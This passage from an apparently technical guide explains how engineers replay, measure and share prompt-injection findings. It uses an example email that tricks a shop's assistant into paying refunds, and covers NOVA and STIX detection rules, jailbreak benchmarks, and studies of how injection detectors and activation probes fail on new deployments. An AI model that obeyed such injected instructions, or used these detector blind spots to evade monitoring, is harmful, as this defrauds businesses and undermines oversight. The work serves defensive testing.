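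The isolation needs testing too. Early versions of Nguyen's software passed their own scripted escape tests, but separate AI agents assigned to attack them demonstrated nine serious weaknesses. All nine arose from things the host machine shared with the isolated environment, such as files the host processed after a run. The final version passed 200 scripted tests, and the attacking agents found no further weaknesses of high or medium severity.

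Before the first run, the engineers write down what counts as success. For this email, it could be "the refund tool receives a call for this order, and the dummy payment service accepts it". A vaguer definition can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on three small open models. Translating harmful requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a typical refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. Of the 50 final answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English.

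A log of refund calls avoids most of this problem. Other goals, such as getting the assistant to reveal confidential information, may need a language model as judge, and its verdicts can vary too. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge called it harmful ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from variation in the judge's verdicts rather than from the attack. A's engineers can use that setting for a judge, but should keep the assistant at the temperature it uses in the live system.

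They should also record whether the assistant noticed the attack and whether it completed the customer's legitimate task. Li and colleagues score both separately from the harm. An assistant that refused to handle any email would prevent the refund, but it would also fail to help the shop's customers with legitimate requests.

### Why one replay proves little

If an attack works 30% of the time, a single replay has a 70% chance of failing, so a team that replayed it only once would probably dismiss a real attack. A single success is not very informative either, because it is compatible with any success rate from about 21% to 100%.

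With the first malicious email, shop A's engineers got 7 refunds in 20 runs. Suppose they run another batch of 20 and get 6. The observed rate is 30%, and a 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. Its formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.30), n is the number of runs (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is centered on 33.2% and extends 18.7 points either way, from about 15% to 52%, so the change from 7 successes to 6 is no sign of a real change. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 22% to 40%.

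Suppose the engineers make a repair and the attack fails in all 20 new runs. If the true success rate is r, the probability of 20 straight failures is (1 − r)²⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 14%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 14%. If the rate was 30% before, the repair has almost certainly helped, but it may not have stopped the attack. An attack that still succeeded 5% of the time would fail 20 times in a row with 36% probability. The engineers need 59 straight failures to bring the upper bound below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

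These calculations assume that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. The engineers should restore the copy to its starting state before each run, or the assistant's memory of one attack may affect the next. They should also switch off any cache that returns stored answers, because 20 copies of one answer count as a single run. Setting the assistant's temperature to 0 would not make one run sufficient, because it changes the system under test, and Monteuuis and colleagues found that some models still vary at that setting.

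Repeating an attack in a single situation can also give a misleadingly precise result. Nguyen ran the same coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so the results varied on only 35. If attacks behave similarly, A's engineers will learn more from 100 runs spread across different orders and conversations than from 100 runs of one conversation. They should group the runs by conversation when analysing the results, since runs from the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together.

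### Testing for local dependence

The engineers can now remove the second email's local details one at a time and replay each version on A. They should mix the versions in one queue instead of testing them on different days, so that a change at the model provider affects all of them equally.

| Version of the email | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
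| Without the order-number format | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Without the refund tool's name | 2 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

Removing the order-number format made no detectable difference, but with so few runs the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 33 points to a rise of about 24. The engineers should therefore write "no difference detected", Nguyen's wording, rather than "no effect".

Removing the tool's name cut the success rate by 50 percentage points. If the name made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 0.2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for small counts like these. The attack therefore depends heavily on the name at A but does not strictly require it, since 2 of the 20 runs without the name still succeeded.

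Deleting the name may also have made the sentence less clear. To check this, the engineers can keep the original email and rename the tool in the test copy. If the success rate drops again, the match between the email and the tool matters. If it stays near 60%, mentioning any plausible tool name may be enough.

A team that tests many details will sometimes find an apparent effect by chance. In a first round of tests, three changes to a coding agent appeared to produce gains of 1.0 to 6.2 percentage points. Nguyen retested them on new tasks under rules fixed in advance, and none passed. The tool-name result is much stronger than those gains, but another 20 runs of both versions would be an easy check.

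All 60 runs were on A, so they cannot show whether the attack transfers. The tool name is specific to the deployment, but it may not stop the attack from working at shop C, which has the same tools. C's model might ignore the email, or it might follow its instructions even without the tool name. In the *LLMail-Inject* competition, attackers often triggered an email tool whose name they did not know.

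Travel agency B has no refund tool, so to test the technique there, the engineers would have to change the email to name the booking tool and request an unauthorised change to a booking. Success would show that the technique transfers with changes, but not that the original email does.

Only replays on B and C can settle these questions. A's engineers would be wrong to call the attack deployment-specific just because it depends on the tool name, since other systems may have a tool with the same name. Even if 20 out of 20 replays on C failed, the attack could still have a success rate of up to about 14% there.

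### Setting a severity and conditions for rechecking

Severity describes how much damage the attack could do to this deployment. It depends on the refund limit, whether staff approve payments, whether they can reverse them, and how many attempts an attacker gets before someone notices. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 60% per email, three emails give an attacker about a 94% chance of a refund.

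An attack with a low success rate can therefore still be severe. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. Conversely, an attack with a high success rate may do little damage if A limits each customer to one small refund. The rating applies only to A, and any other deployment needs its own.

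The record should also list the changes after which the engineers must test the attack again:

- a new model version or reasoning setting
- a new system prompt
- a new, renamed or removed tool, or a change in its permissions
- a new data source, or memory that carries over between conversations
- a change to the filters or to the software that assembles the prompt
- a fixed date, in case the model's provider has changed something without announcing it

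Renaming the refund tool is an obvious reason to retest this email, because the attack depends strongly on the tool's name. The engineers should also retest attacks that failed earlier, since a new tool or looser filter may make them work. After each repair, they should run ordinary refund requests to check that the assistant still handles them correctly.

### Turning the finding into rules at three levels

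The security researcher Thomas Roccia has proposed treating suspicious prompts as "indicators of prompt compromise", by analogy with ordinary indicators of compromise. Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) quotes his definition of them as "patterns or artifacts within prompts submitted to Large Language Models" that suggest exploitation, abuse or misuse. He divides them into four groups:

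- manipulation of the prompt, including injections and jailbreaks
- use of the model's legitimate functions for harmful purposes
- suspicious patterns, such as reused templates or disguised characters
- abnormal outputs, such as a leaked system prompt

The last group fits the definition poorly because outputs are not part of the submitted prompt. It is still useful at A, where an unexplained refund is better evidence of a successful attack than the email's wording.

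Roccia also created the rule format NOVA, which he publishes under the name fr0gger, in *NOVA*, and describes as a beta version. A rule can contain five parts. "Meta" holds a description and the author's name. "Keywords" lists exact text or character patterns. "Semantics" gives a phrase and the similarity in meaning required for a match. "Llm" contains a question for a language model, with a threshold for its answer. "Condition" states which matches trigger the rule. The second email could lead to this rule, with placeholders for the attacker's text:

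```
rule EmailDirectsAssistantToRefund
{
    meta:
        description = "Email text that directs the assistant to pay money"
        author = "Shop A"

    keywords:
        $exact = "PLACEHOLDER: SENTENCE FROM THE EMAIL"

    semantics:
        $similar = "placeholder: summary of that sentence" (0.6)

    llm:
        $technique = "Does this email give orders to an AI assistant?" (0.7)

    condition:
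        keywords.$exact or semantics.$similar or llm.$technique
}
```

The condition uses "or", so any one of the three matches triggers the rule. The engineers can also write three separate rules with one match each, to make it easier to count the false alarms from each level.

The exact-text rule is fast and takes little compute. Like a file hash, it is precise, but a small change to the text defeats it. The test for local dependence can help choose better keywords. For example, if A's refund tool has an unusual internal name, that name is a good keyword because few customers have reason to write it and leaving it out removes most of the attack's success rate. But the same keyword may be useless at a company with different tools.

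The similar-meaning rule can catch a reworded email, but it is also more likely to flag an honest customer who asks for a refund, and lowering the required similarity increases that risk. A similarity of 0.6 in one embedding model may indicate a different degree of resemblance in another, so the record should name the model and its version.

The technique rule applies most widely. Its question does not mention refunds, so it could also flag an email that orders B's assistant to change a booking. But A has to pay for a language model to read every email, wait for its answer and accept some inconsistent verdicts. The model may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it reads the attacker's text.

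Joining the levels with "and" reduces false alarms, but a rule that requires a keyword will then miss any rewording that omits that keyword. A receiving organisation also needs software that can evaluate every part of the rule. Without an embedding model and a language model, only the keyword part will work.

Some rules are based on weaker evidence than a real attack text. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reposted, Roccia wrote NOVA rules for four cases of misuse reported by Anthropic. Anthropic had not published the actual prompts, so he used AI models to help write prompts the criminals might have used. He says these are mainly assumptions. A match with an invented prompt does not show that the rule would catch the original. A's engineers have the actual email and can test their rules on it, on their own variations and on ordinary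 customer mail before considering release.

### Expressing the record in STIX

The standards organisation OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1 of the STIX format, which describes threats as linked objects. The object for a detection rule is called an Indicator.

dogesec, a company that makes threat-intelligence software, recommends keeping the observed text separate from its interpretation. It created a custom object called "ai-prompt" for the text and uses an Indicator for the suspected intent, the detection rule and the analyst's confidence. Analysts can then revise their assessment without changing the evidence. A further link can connect the Indicator to a technique in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

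Dogesec first used STIX's own pattern language, which matched the exact prompt. In a later post, the company replaced this with a complete NOVA rule inside the Indicator, because small changes in wording defeat exact matching. It also points out that STIX patterns do not account for a system's permissions or the rest of the conversation.

An Indicator for A's finding might contain the following fields. The "extensions" part is a custom addition, which STIX permits:

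```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--UUID",
  "created": "2026-10-05T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-10-05T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Email directs assistant to issue refund",
  "description": "12 successes in 20 runs on A. Not tested elsewhere.",
  "pattern_type": "nova",
  "pattern": "PLACEHOLDER: THE NOVA RULE",
  "valid_from": "2026-10-05T09:00:00.000Z",
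  "valid_until": "2027-01-05T09:00:00.000Z",
  "confidence": 80,
  "labels": ["iopc.prompt_manipulation"],
  "extensions": {
    "extension-definition--UUID": {
      "extension_type": "property-extension",
      "claimed_for": "deployment A",
      "model_version": "PLACEHOLDER: EXACT VERSION",
      "system_prompt_hash": "PLACEHOLDER: HASH",
      "entry_point": "customer email, as tool result",
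      "capabilities": ["refund without human approval"],
      "filters": ["PLACEHOLDER: NAME AND VERSION"],
      "severity_on_this_deployment": "high",
      "recheck_after": ["model change", "prompt change",
                        "tool change", "filter change"]
    }
  }
}
```

The standard fields "valid_from" and "valid_until" give only the dates between which the rule is valid, so the extension has to record the configuration under which the attack works and conditions such as "until A renames its refund tool". Its most important field is "claimed_for", which names the deployments that the claim covers. A can use the hash to check whether its system prompt has changed, but other companies can't use it to judge whether theirs is similar, so the record also describes the relevant capabilities in words.

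Software that does not recognise the extension may ignore it, so the engineers should repeat the main limits in the ordinary "description" field, as in this example. When a recheck changes the result, they can issue a new version with a later "modified" time, or mark the Indicator as revoked if they no longer stand by the rule. The rule may remain useful after a repair because it can still detect attempts at the attack.

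"Confidence" describes how much the analyst trusts the record, not how often the attack succeeds. The record of an attack that works in 2% of attempts can deserve high confidence if the team has tested the attack thoroughly.

Automatic conversion can lose these distinctions. The later dogesec post converts records from PromptIntel, a catalogue of hostile prompts. Nova Hunting, the project behind NOVA, links the catalogue to its tools. The conversion takes "valid_from" from the date the catalogue entry was created and "confidence" from users' average rating. The post's sample entry has no ratings and an average of 0, so the recipient would receive a confidence of 0. The entry lists the severity as medium, but the rule inside it lists it as high. The entry names the model only as "GPT-4" and includes no system prompt or tools, so a recipient cannot tell which deployment either severity refers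 to.

### Common errors

- Recording only the prompt. Without the configuration, nobody can reproduce the attack or tell whether a later failure comes from a repair or from a different setup. A team that has lost the configuration should say so in the record and not fill the gaps with today's settings.
- Replaying the attack on the bare model. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, took 15 prompts that had jailbroken GPT-OSS-20B on its own and inserted them at 29 points in the work of a sales assistant built on the same model. Success rates ranged from 13% to 87%, depending on the point. Some harmful requests that had failed on the bare model succeeded when the attacker adapted them to the assistant's context. The experiment covered only one assistant and judged its text, not actual damage.
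- Counting the attempt that led to the discovery. People notice attacks because they succeeded, so including that attempt raises the rate. Wicaksono and colleagues found that attacks refined inside the assistant lost 50% to 80% of their effectiveness when they resubmitted them in the same contexts.
- Treating one refusal as proof of safety. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports an experiment in which Llama 2-7B received each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak. For half of the requests, a language model judged at least one answer harmful. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, since 100 answers also give the judge 100 chances to make a mistake.
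- Changing several parts at once. If A's engineers remove the tool name and change the model in the same test, they cannot tell which change stopped the attack.
- Deleting the record after a repair. The engineers need the original email and configuration to notice if a later update makes the attack work again.

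## Checking that a signature works on systems it was not built from

Shop A's engineers have a rule that flags the malicious email and leaves most of A's ordinary mail alone. Before B or C installs it, someone has to check whether it does the same on that shop's mail. The usual way of testing a detector overestimates how well it will work at another shop.

### Why a random split flatters a detector

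In the usual test, developers shuffle a collection of attacks and legitimate inputs, build the detector from most of it, and measure how well the detector classifies the rest. Both parts contain examples from the same sources, and examples from the same source often resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with attacks.

Suppose A's engineers train a detector on 1,000 attack emails they wrote themselves and 1,000 real customer emails. The attack emails all contain order numbers from the test shop, which start with the same two digits. The detector can classify every email correctly from those digits alone. If the engineers split the emails randomly into training and test sets, the attack emails in the test set contain the digits too, so the detector scores 100%. It might catch no attacks at C, where attackers would use C's order numbers.

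Public datasets have the same weakness. Many contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can label a text correctly by recognizing which dataset it came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, warns that a detector may learn that prompts formatted like WildJailbreak, a jailbreak dataset, are malicious and that text formatted like the Enron emails is harmless.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

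Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) keeps a whole source away from the detector until the test:

1. Collect K datasets from different sources, D₁ to D_K.
2. Set one of them, Dᵢ, aside.
3. Train the detector on all the others.
4. Test it on Dᵢ.
5. Start again with a new detector and a different Dᵢ, until every dataset has been left out once.

As a formula, the result for dataset i is:

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D \ Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

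Here f is the detector, D \ Dᵢ is all the datasets except Dᵢ, and the metric can be accuracy or any other measure. Researchers in other areas of machine learning had already used this kind of test. Fomin, who works for the security vendor Zenity, applied it to detectors of malicious prompts.

He collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, attempts to extract secrets, and ordinary text. He merged two that used the same system prompt, so there were 17 rounds of testing.

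Fomin's main detector was a linear probe. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. He trained probes on the activations of four models.

He measured the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of legitimate inputs flagged at each alarm threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

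| Model | AUC with random splits | AUC with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The real gap may be larger for some models, because Fomin chose each model's layer for this comparison based on the layer's accuracy in the leave-one-out test.

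Pooling could instead lower the AUC, even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. The AUC with datasets left out combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Calculating AUC separately for each dataset avoids this problem. Among the six datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

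Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a familiar source with accuracy on the same source when the probe had never seen it:

| Dataset | Main content | Accuracy, source seen in training | Accuracy, source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and hijacked instructions | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
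| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attempts to override instructions | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Manipulated context | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy figures for each dataset come from different samples, so the smallest gaps may not be meaningful. The Enron result matters most for a business like shop A. A probe trained without these emails flagged 17.4% of them, although all were harmless.

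The type of attack did not reliably predict how well the probe performed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Performance also varied by model. InjecAgent consists of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and the probe caught 98.9% of them on Llama-3.1-8B but 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, it caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on the layer. A good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work on another, even within the same family.

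### Looking for features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. He trained a classifier on these features and checked how much each feature's weight changed when he left out a dataset. He called the result retention:

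rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when training includes all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum corresponds to the dataset whose removal weakens the feature most. A retention near 1 means the feature keeps nearly all its weight whichever dataset is removed. A value near 0 means the weight depends almost entirely on one dataset, and a negative value means that removing a dataset switches the feature from indicating attacks to indicating harmless text, or the reverse. One feature kept only 3% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

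Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. An engineer can use retention to see which features to distrust in an explanation of an alarm, but deleting those features does not repair the detector.

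He also tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B. The figures are changes in the overall leave-one-out result, in percentage points:

- training the detector against a second classifier that tries to identify the dataset: +0.4, with unstable results between runs
- removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset: −1.75
- giving prompts from small datasets more weight: −1.0
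- doing the same less strongly: −0.5
- balancing the categories of attack: −0.8
- balancing malicious and harmless prompts: between −0.1 and 0
- setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B to zero: +0.7

None of the remedies came near to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on attacks from the LLMail-Inject competition by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points. Removing random directions had almost no effect, so the 16 must have contained information about attacks as well as about the dataset. This makes it hard to remove the dataset information without losing some of the attack information. Fomin did not tune the remedies exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

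He states several other limits. His detector needs access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack. The result depends on the choice of datasets, and very similar datasets will understate the gap. The test also uses fixed attacks, so a detector that scores well may still fail against an adaptive attacker.

### Two detectors with opposite failures

Fomin also tested two free text-only classifiers, ProtectAI Guard v2 and Deepset prompt-injection v2, at their normal thresholds. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

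Each detector looks good to a buyer who sees only one of the two figures. A detector that flagged 82.4% of all inputs at random would catch 82.4% of attacks, so most of Deepset's apparent success comes from flagging nearly everything. ProtectAI's detector is only slightly better than chance at detecting indirect injections, but it caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password. It could be useful for a chatbot that guards a secret, but shop A needs protection from hostile emails.

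These results might improve at other thresholds. Fomin also had to convert multi-turn conversations into plain text with speaker labels, which may not be the format the detectors' developers intended.

Detectors can be compared fairly only at the same false positive rate. With the probe's threshold set to match the 3.0% rate of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and LlamaGuard caught 27.4%. At the 0.4% rate of Meta's PromptGuard 2, the probe caught 20.5% and PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%. Fomin claims in his summary that the probe beats PromptGuard 2 on indirect injections at matched rates, but in his own figures it does worse. Because he works for a vendor, his comparisons with other companies' detectors deserve more caution than the leave-one-out gap, which is unfavorable to his own probe.

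The same study applies to the part of A's NOVA rule that sends a question to a language model. Fomin had Llama-3.1-8B judge the same inputs with four different prompts. Depending on the prompt, it detected between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, with a false positive rate between 0.5% and 18.9%. The prompt that detected 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. Changing the wording of the question or the model that answers it therefore creates a new signature, which needs its own test.

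### Leaving out one deployment at a time

This method can use whole deployments instead of datasets. A team collects attacks and ordinary traffic from each deployment, sets one deployment aside, builds the signature from the others, and tests it on the one set aside. If the signature is a hand-written rule, its author must not have read the attacks from that deployment.

If A's engineers have tried the refund email on both A and C, the same text will be in both sets of data. Holding out C's data for testing would then still test the signature on an email it was built from, because the email is also in A's data. If an attack or any rewording of it is in the test, the team should remove the attack and all its rewordings from the building data.

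With A, B and C, the three rounds test different things. The following results are invented, with 200 attacks and 10,000 legitimate inputs in each test:

| Deployment left out | Signature built from | What is new in the test | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A and B | The model | 82% | 0.4% |
| B | A and C | The application | 45% | 2.1% |
| A | B and C | Only the combination | 88% | 0.3% |

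Leaving out A is the easiest test because B and C between them already have A's model and tools. In this example, a new application reduces the signature's performance more than a new model does. The signature may depend on how people write to shops, and travel customers write differently.

None of the three rounds tests a new model and a new application together. The team needs a fourth deployment, D, to do that, such as a travel agency that uses C's model. It can then build the signature from A alone and test it on B, C and D. If the signature works on B and C but fails on D, it works when either the model or the application changes, but not when both do.

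The detection rates in the table average about 72%, and the false positive rates about 0.9%. B would get 45% and 2.1%, so a report that gives only the averages would mislead B's engineers. The team should report the worst result for each measure beside the average, with the number of attacks tested. The lowest of many rates is partly low by chance, and the team can estimate how much by testing again on new attacks.

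In *MECHAUDIT-40*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that a detector's average result can be far better than its worst. They tested detectors on 40 attack methods and five open models, leaving out one method at a time. A simple classifier based on short runs of words and characters caught 92.7% of attacks on average but 0% of those from its worst method. Their own detector caught 81.1% on average and 50.4% for its worst method. The 50.4% is itself an average over the five models, and on Qwen3-4B the detector caught 0% of cases of one attack that plants a backdoor in the model.

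### Fixing the threshold before the test

A team that picks the threshold after seeing the test attacks is using information that a new customer would not have. The same applies to choosing the layer of a probe or the wording of a question. Before seeing the test attacks, the team can either carry over the threshold from the old deployments or set one on the new deployment's ordinary traffic, for example so that the signature flags 1% of it. The second method needs no examples of attacks on the new deployment, but the traffic used to set the threshold must be separate from the traffic used to measure false positives.

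Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, compared these options. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel service. They built detectors from two of these applications and tested them on the other two, for all six possible pairs, with six open models. The table shows the median share of successful attacks, meaning those the agent fell for, that each detector flagged in the new applications:

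| Detector | Threshold from the old applications | Threshold from the new application's traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe trained with matched harmless examples | 82% | 74% |
| Text classifier trained with the same examples | 38% | 87% |

The text classifier looks useless with the old threshold and very good with a new one. A team that tested only the old threshold might discard a signature that just needs a new threshold. The columns have different numbers of false alarms, so the table cannot be used to judge which way of setting the threshold is better overall.

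### Shortcuts that all deployments share

Testing a detector on a held-out deployment does not reveal that it relies on a shortcut if the shortcut works on every deployment in the test. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation and usually make the tool result longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a detector from seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result, without using activations or text. It reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.96 in applications it was not trained on, close to the probes' results.

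Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on two kinds of matched examples. A "clean twin" is the same point in the same conversation without the injection. A "look-alike" has the same formatting as the injection but contains a harmless notice. In new applications, with the default threshold, the standard probe flagged a median of 70% of clean twins and 94% of look-alikes. When they added both kinds to the training data, the figures fell to 6% and 10%.

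The improvement also made the probe miss more attacks without special formatting. In new applications, it flagged 58% of them, down from 95%. The agent ignored most of the attacks that the probe missed. The researchers used only one benchmark and one system prompt, and results on real traffic may differ.

A's engineers can make similar examples for the refund email. The clean twin would be the same customer conversation without the instruction to the assistant. The look-alike would keep the email's layout and replace the instruction with harmless text, such as a notice about opening hours. If the rule flags either one, it is reacting to something other than the attack.

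### Why rare attacks produce so many false alarms

A signature that keeps its detection and false positive rates on a new deployment may still be useless there, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a deployment gets a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and a signature catches 70% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.4%. It flags 70 attacks, but also about 4,000 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so only about one alert in 58 is real.

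The share of alerts that are real is:

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

Here d is the detection rate (0.70), f is the false positive rate (0.004), and π is the share of requests that are attacks (0.0001). With these values, 1.7% of the signature's alerts would be real. If 1% of requests were attacks, the same signature would give 7,000 true alerts and 3,960 false ones per million requests, so 64% of its alerts would be real.

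For half the alerts to be real at the lower attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.007%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the team would need about 43,000 legitimate requests in a row without a false alarm. A test on 1,000 harmless prompts is too small to distinguish a good signature from one that would overwhelm the staff with false alarms.

The time needed to handle alerts also depends on how they are reviewed. At five minutes each, a person would take about 339 hours to review the 4,070 alerts. A second automatic check that takes one second per alert would finish in 68 minutes. Kale and Vishwanath calculated the review load for traffic in which 1% of tool results carried an attack. With the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe sent 315,000 of every million results to the second check, compared with 74,000 for the probe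 trained with matched examples. At one second each, those checks would take about 88 hours and 21 hours, respectively.

### Signatures in a model's internal activations

Some researchers hope that activations will give more general signatures than text, because an attacker can reword an email while its effect inside the model stays similar. Results from 2026 are mixed on whether such a signature works on a model other than the one it was built from.

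Copying a probe's weights from one model to another is unlikely to work. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for harmful responses in four model families. Each probe worked well on its own model, with an AUC of about 0.97, but the probes' weights pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities below 0.02 (1 would mean the same direction). The models may still detect harm in the same way, because each model develops its own internal coordinates during training, and the same concept could be represented by different numbers in each.

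A probe may also work less well after a developer trains the same model further. In the same study, probes built on the finished versions of Mistral and Llama reached an AUC of only about 0.70 to 0.72 on the versions from before safety training. An ordinary model update probably changes the activations less than safety training does, but A's engineers should still retest a probe after every update.

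A team can instead keep the method and recalibrate it on each model. Guo and colleagues combined a classifier trained on known attacks with a measure of how far a model's activations depart from normal. They adjusted both parts using harmless inputs to the model being tested. When they left a whole category of attacks out of training, the detector still caught 78.1% of the attacks in that category, with a false positive rate of 0.66%.

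Without that adjustment, the detector caught only 5.0% of attacks from a new category on a model it had not seen. The AUC was still 0.915, which would look good if reported alone. Guo and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to the borrowed threshold. But the average false positive rate was 0.69%, almost the same as before, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks only by raising more false alarms. The detector apparently needs its whole picture of normal activations adjusted to the new model, not just its threshold.

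An alarm from this detector means that the model has processed input resembling an attack, but it does not predict whether the attack will succeed. When Guo and colleagues tried to predict success from the activations, they got an AUC between 0.51 and 0.52, little better than guessing.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers trained a separate probe on each of eight models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. In tests where the application, the type of attack and the system prompt were all new, the probes reached AUCs of 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used the same test results to choose the best layer for each model. The tests also used AgentDojo, where Kale and Vishwanath got similar figures from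 conversation position and text length. A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, so its performance does not depend only on details of AgentDojo, though it could still be detecting injections from longer tool results.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a headline AUC of 0.998 for an injection probe on an agent that operates a computer screen. When the test compared real injections with a scrambled control, the AUC fell to 0.489, about the same as guessing. The probe gave the control an average score of 0.997, higher than the 0.966 it gave the real injections.

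Detectors that use a model's answers don't need access to its activations, but they too can perform worse on other models. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) trained detectors on the answers of one small model and tested them on those of another. Transfer was best between two Qwen models, with an AUC of 0.95. A detector trained on the answers of DistilGPT2, an older model, reached only 0.62 to 0.82 on other models. Transfer between two models also depended on the direction, as it does for attacks.

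A small open model could make activation signatures easier to transfer between systems. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read recorded conversations from other models and applied a probe built for Qwen3-8B to its activations. The probe worked about as well as those built for the models that had produced the conversations. Shops A and C could each run the same small model beside their assistant and share one probe, even if neither has access to its main model's internals. They would still need to test the probe on their own mail, because their customers differ even when the model reading the mail is the same.

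## Using findings in tests before release

A signature is only one part of shop A's defences. Before A releases a new version of its assistant, the engineers need to know whether the whole deployment still pays refunds to people who are not entitled to them. They can test this with three sets of attacks: replays of local findings, variants of transferable findings, and held-out attacks that nobody used to build the defences.

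The replay set contains attacks that once worked on A, such as the two malicious emails. If they all fail, the known holes in A are still closed. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar frozen set of past failures and important everyday cases, run automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval method or document collection changes.

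Replays cover very little beyond the original incident. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records an agent's run and replays it with chosen parts running live. For a wrong refund, developers can keep the recorded tool call and run only the refund tool's new code. The test then costs almost nothing, and its result doesn't vary with the model's output. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in six such incidents. Their tests caught every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. But 110 of the changes made no difference for the one input in each recording, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. For example, a refund cap that stops the recorded amount might fail for another amount. These tests also don't check whether the email still tricks the model, so A needs live runs as well.

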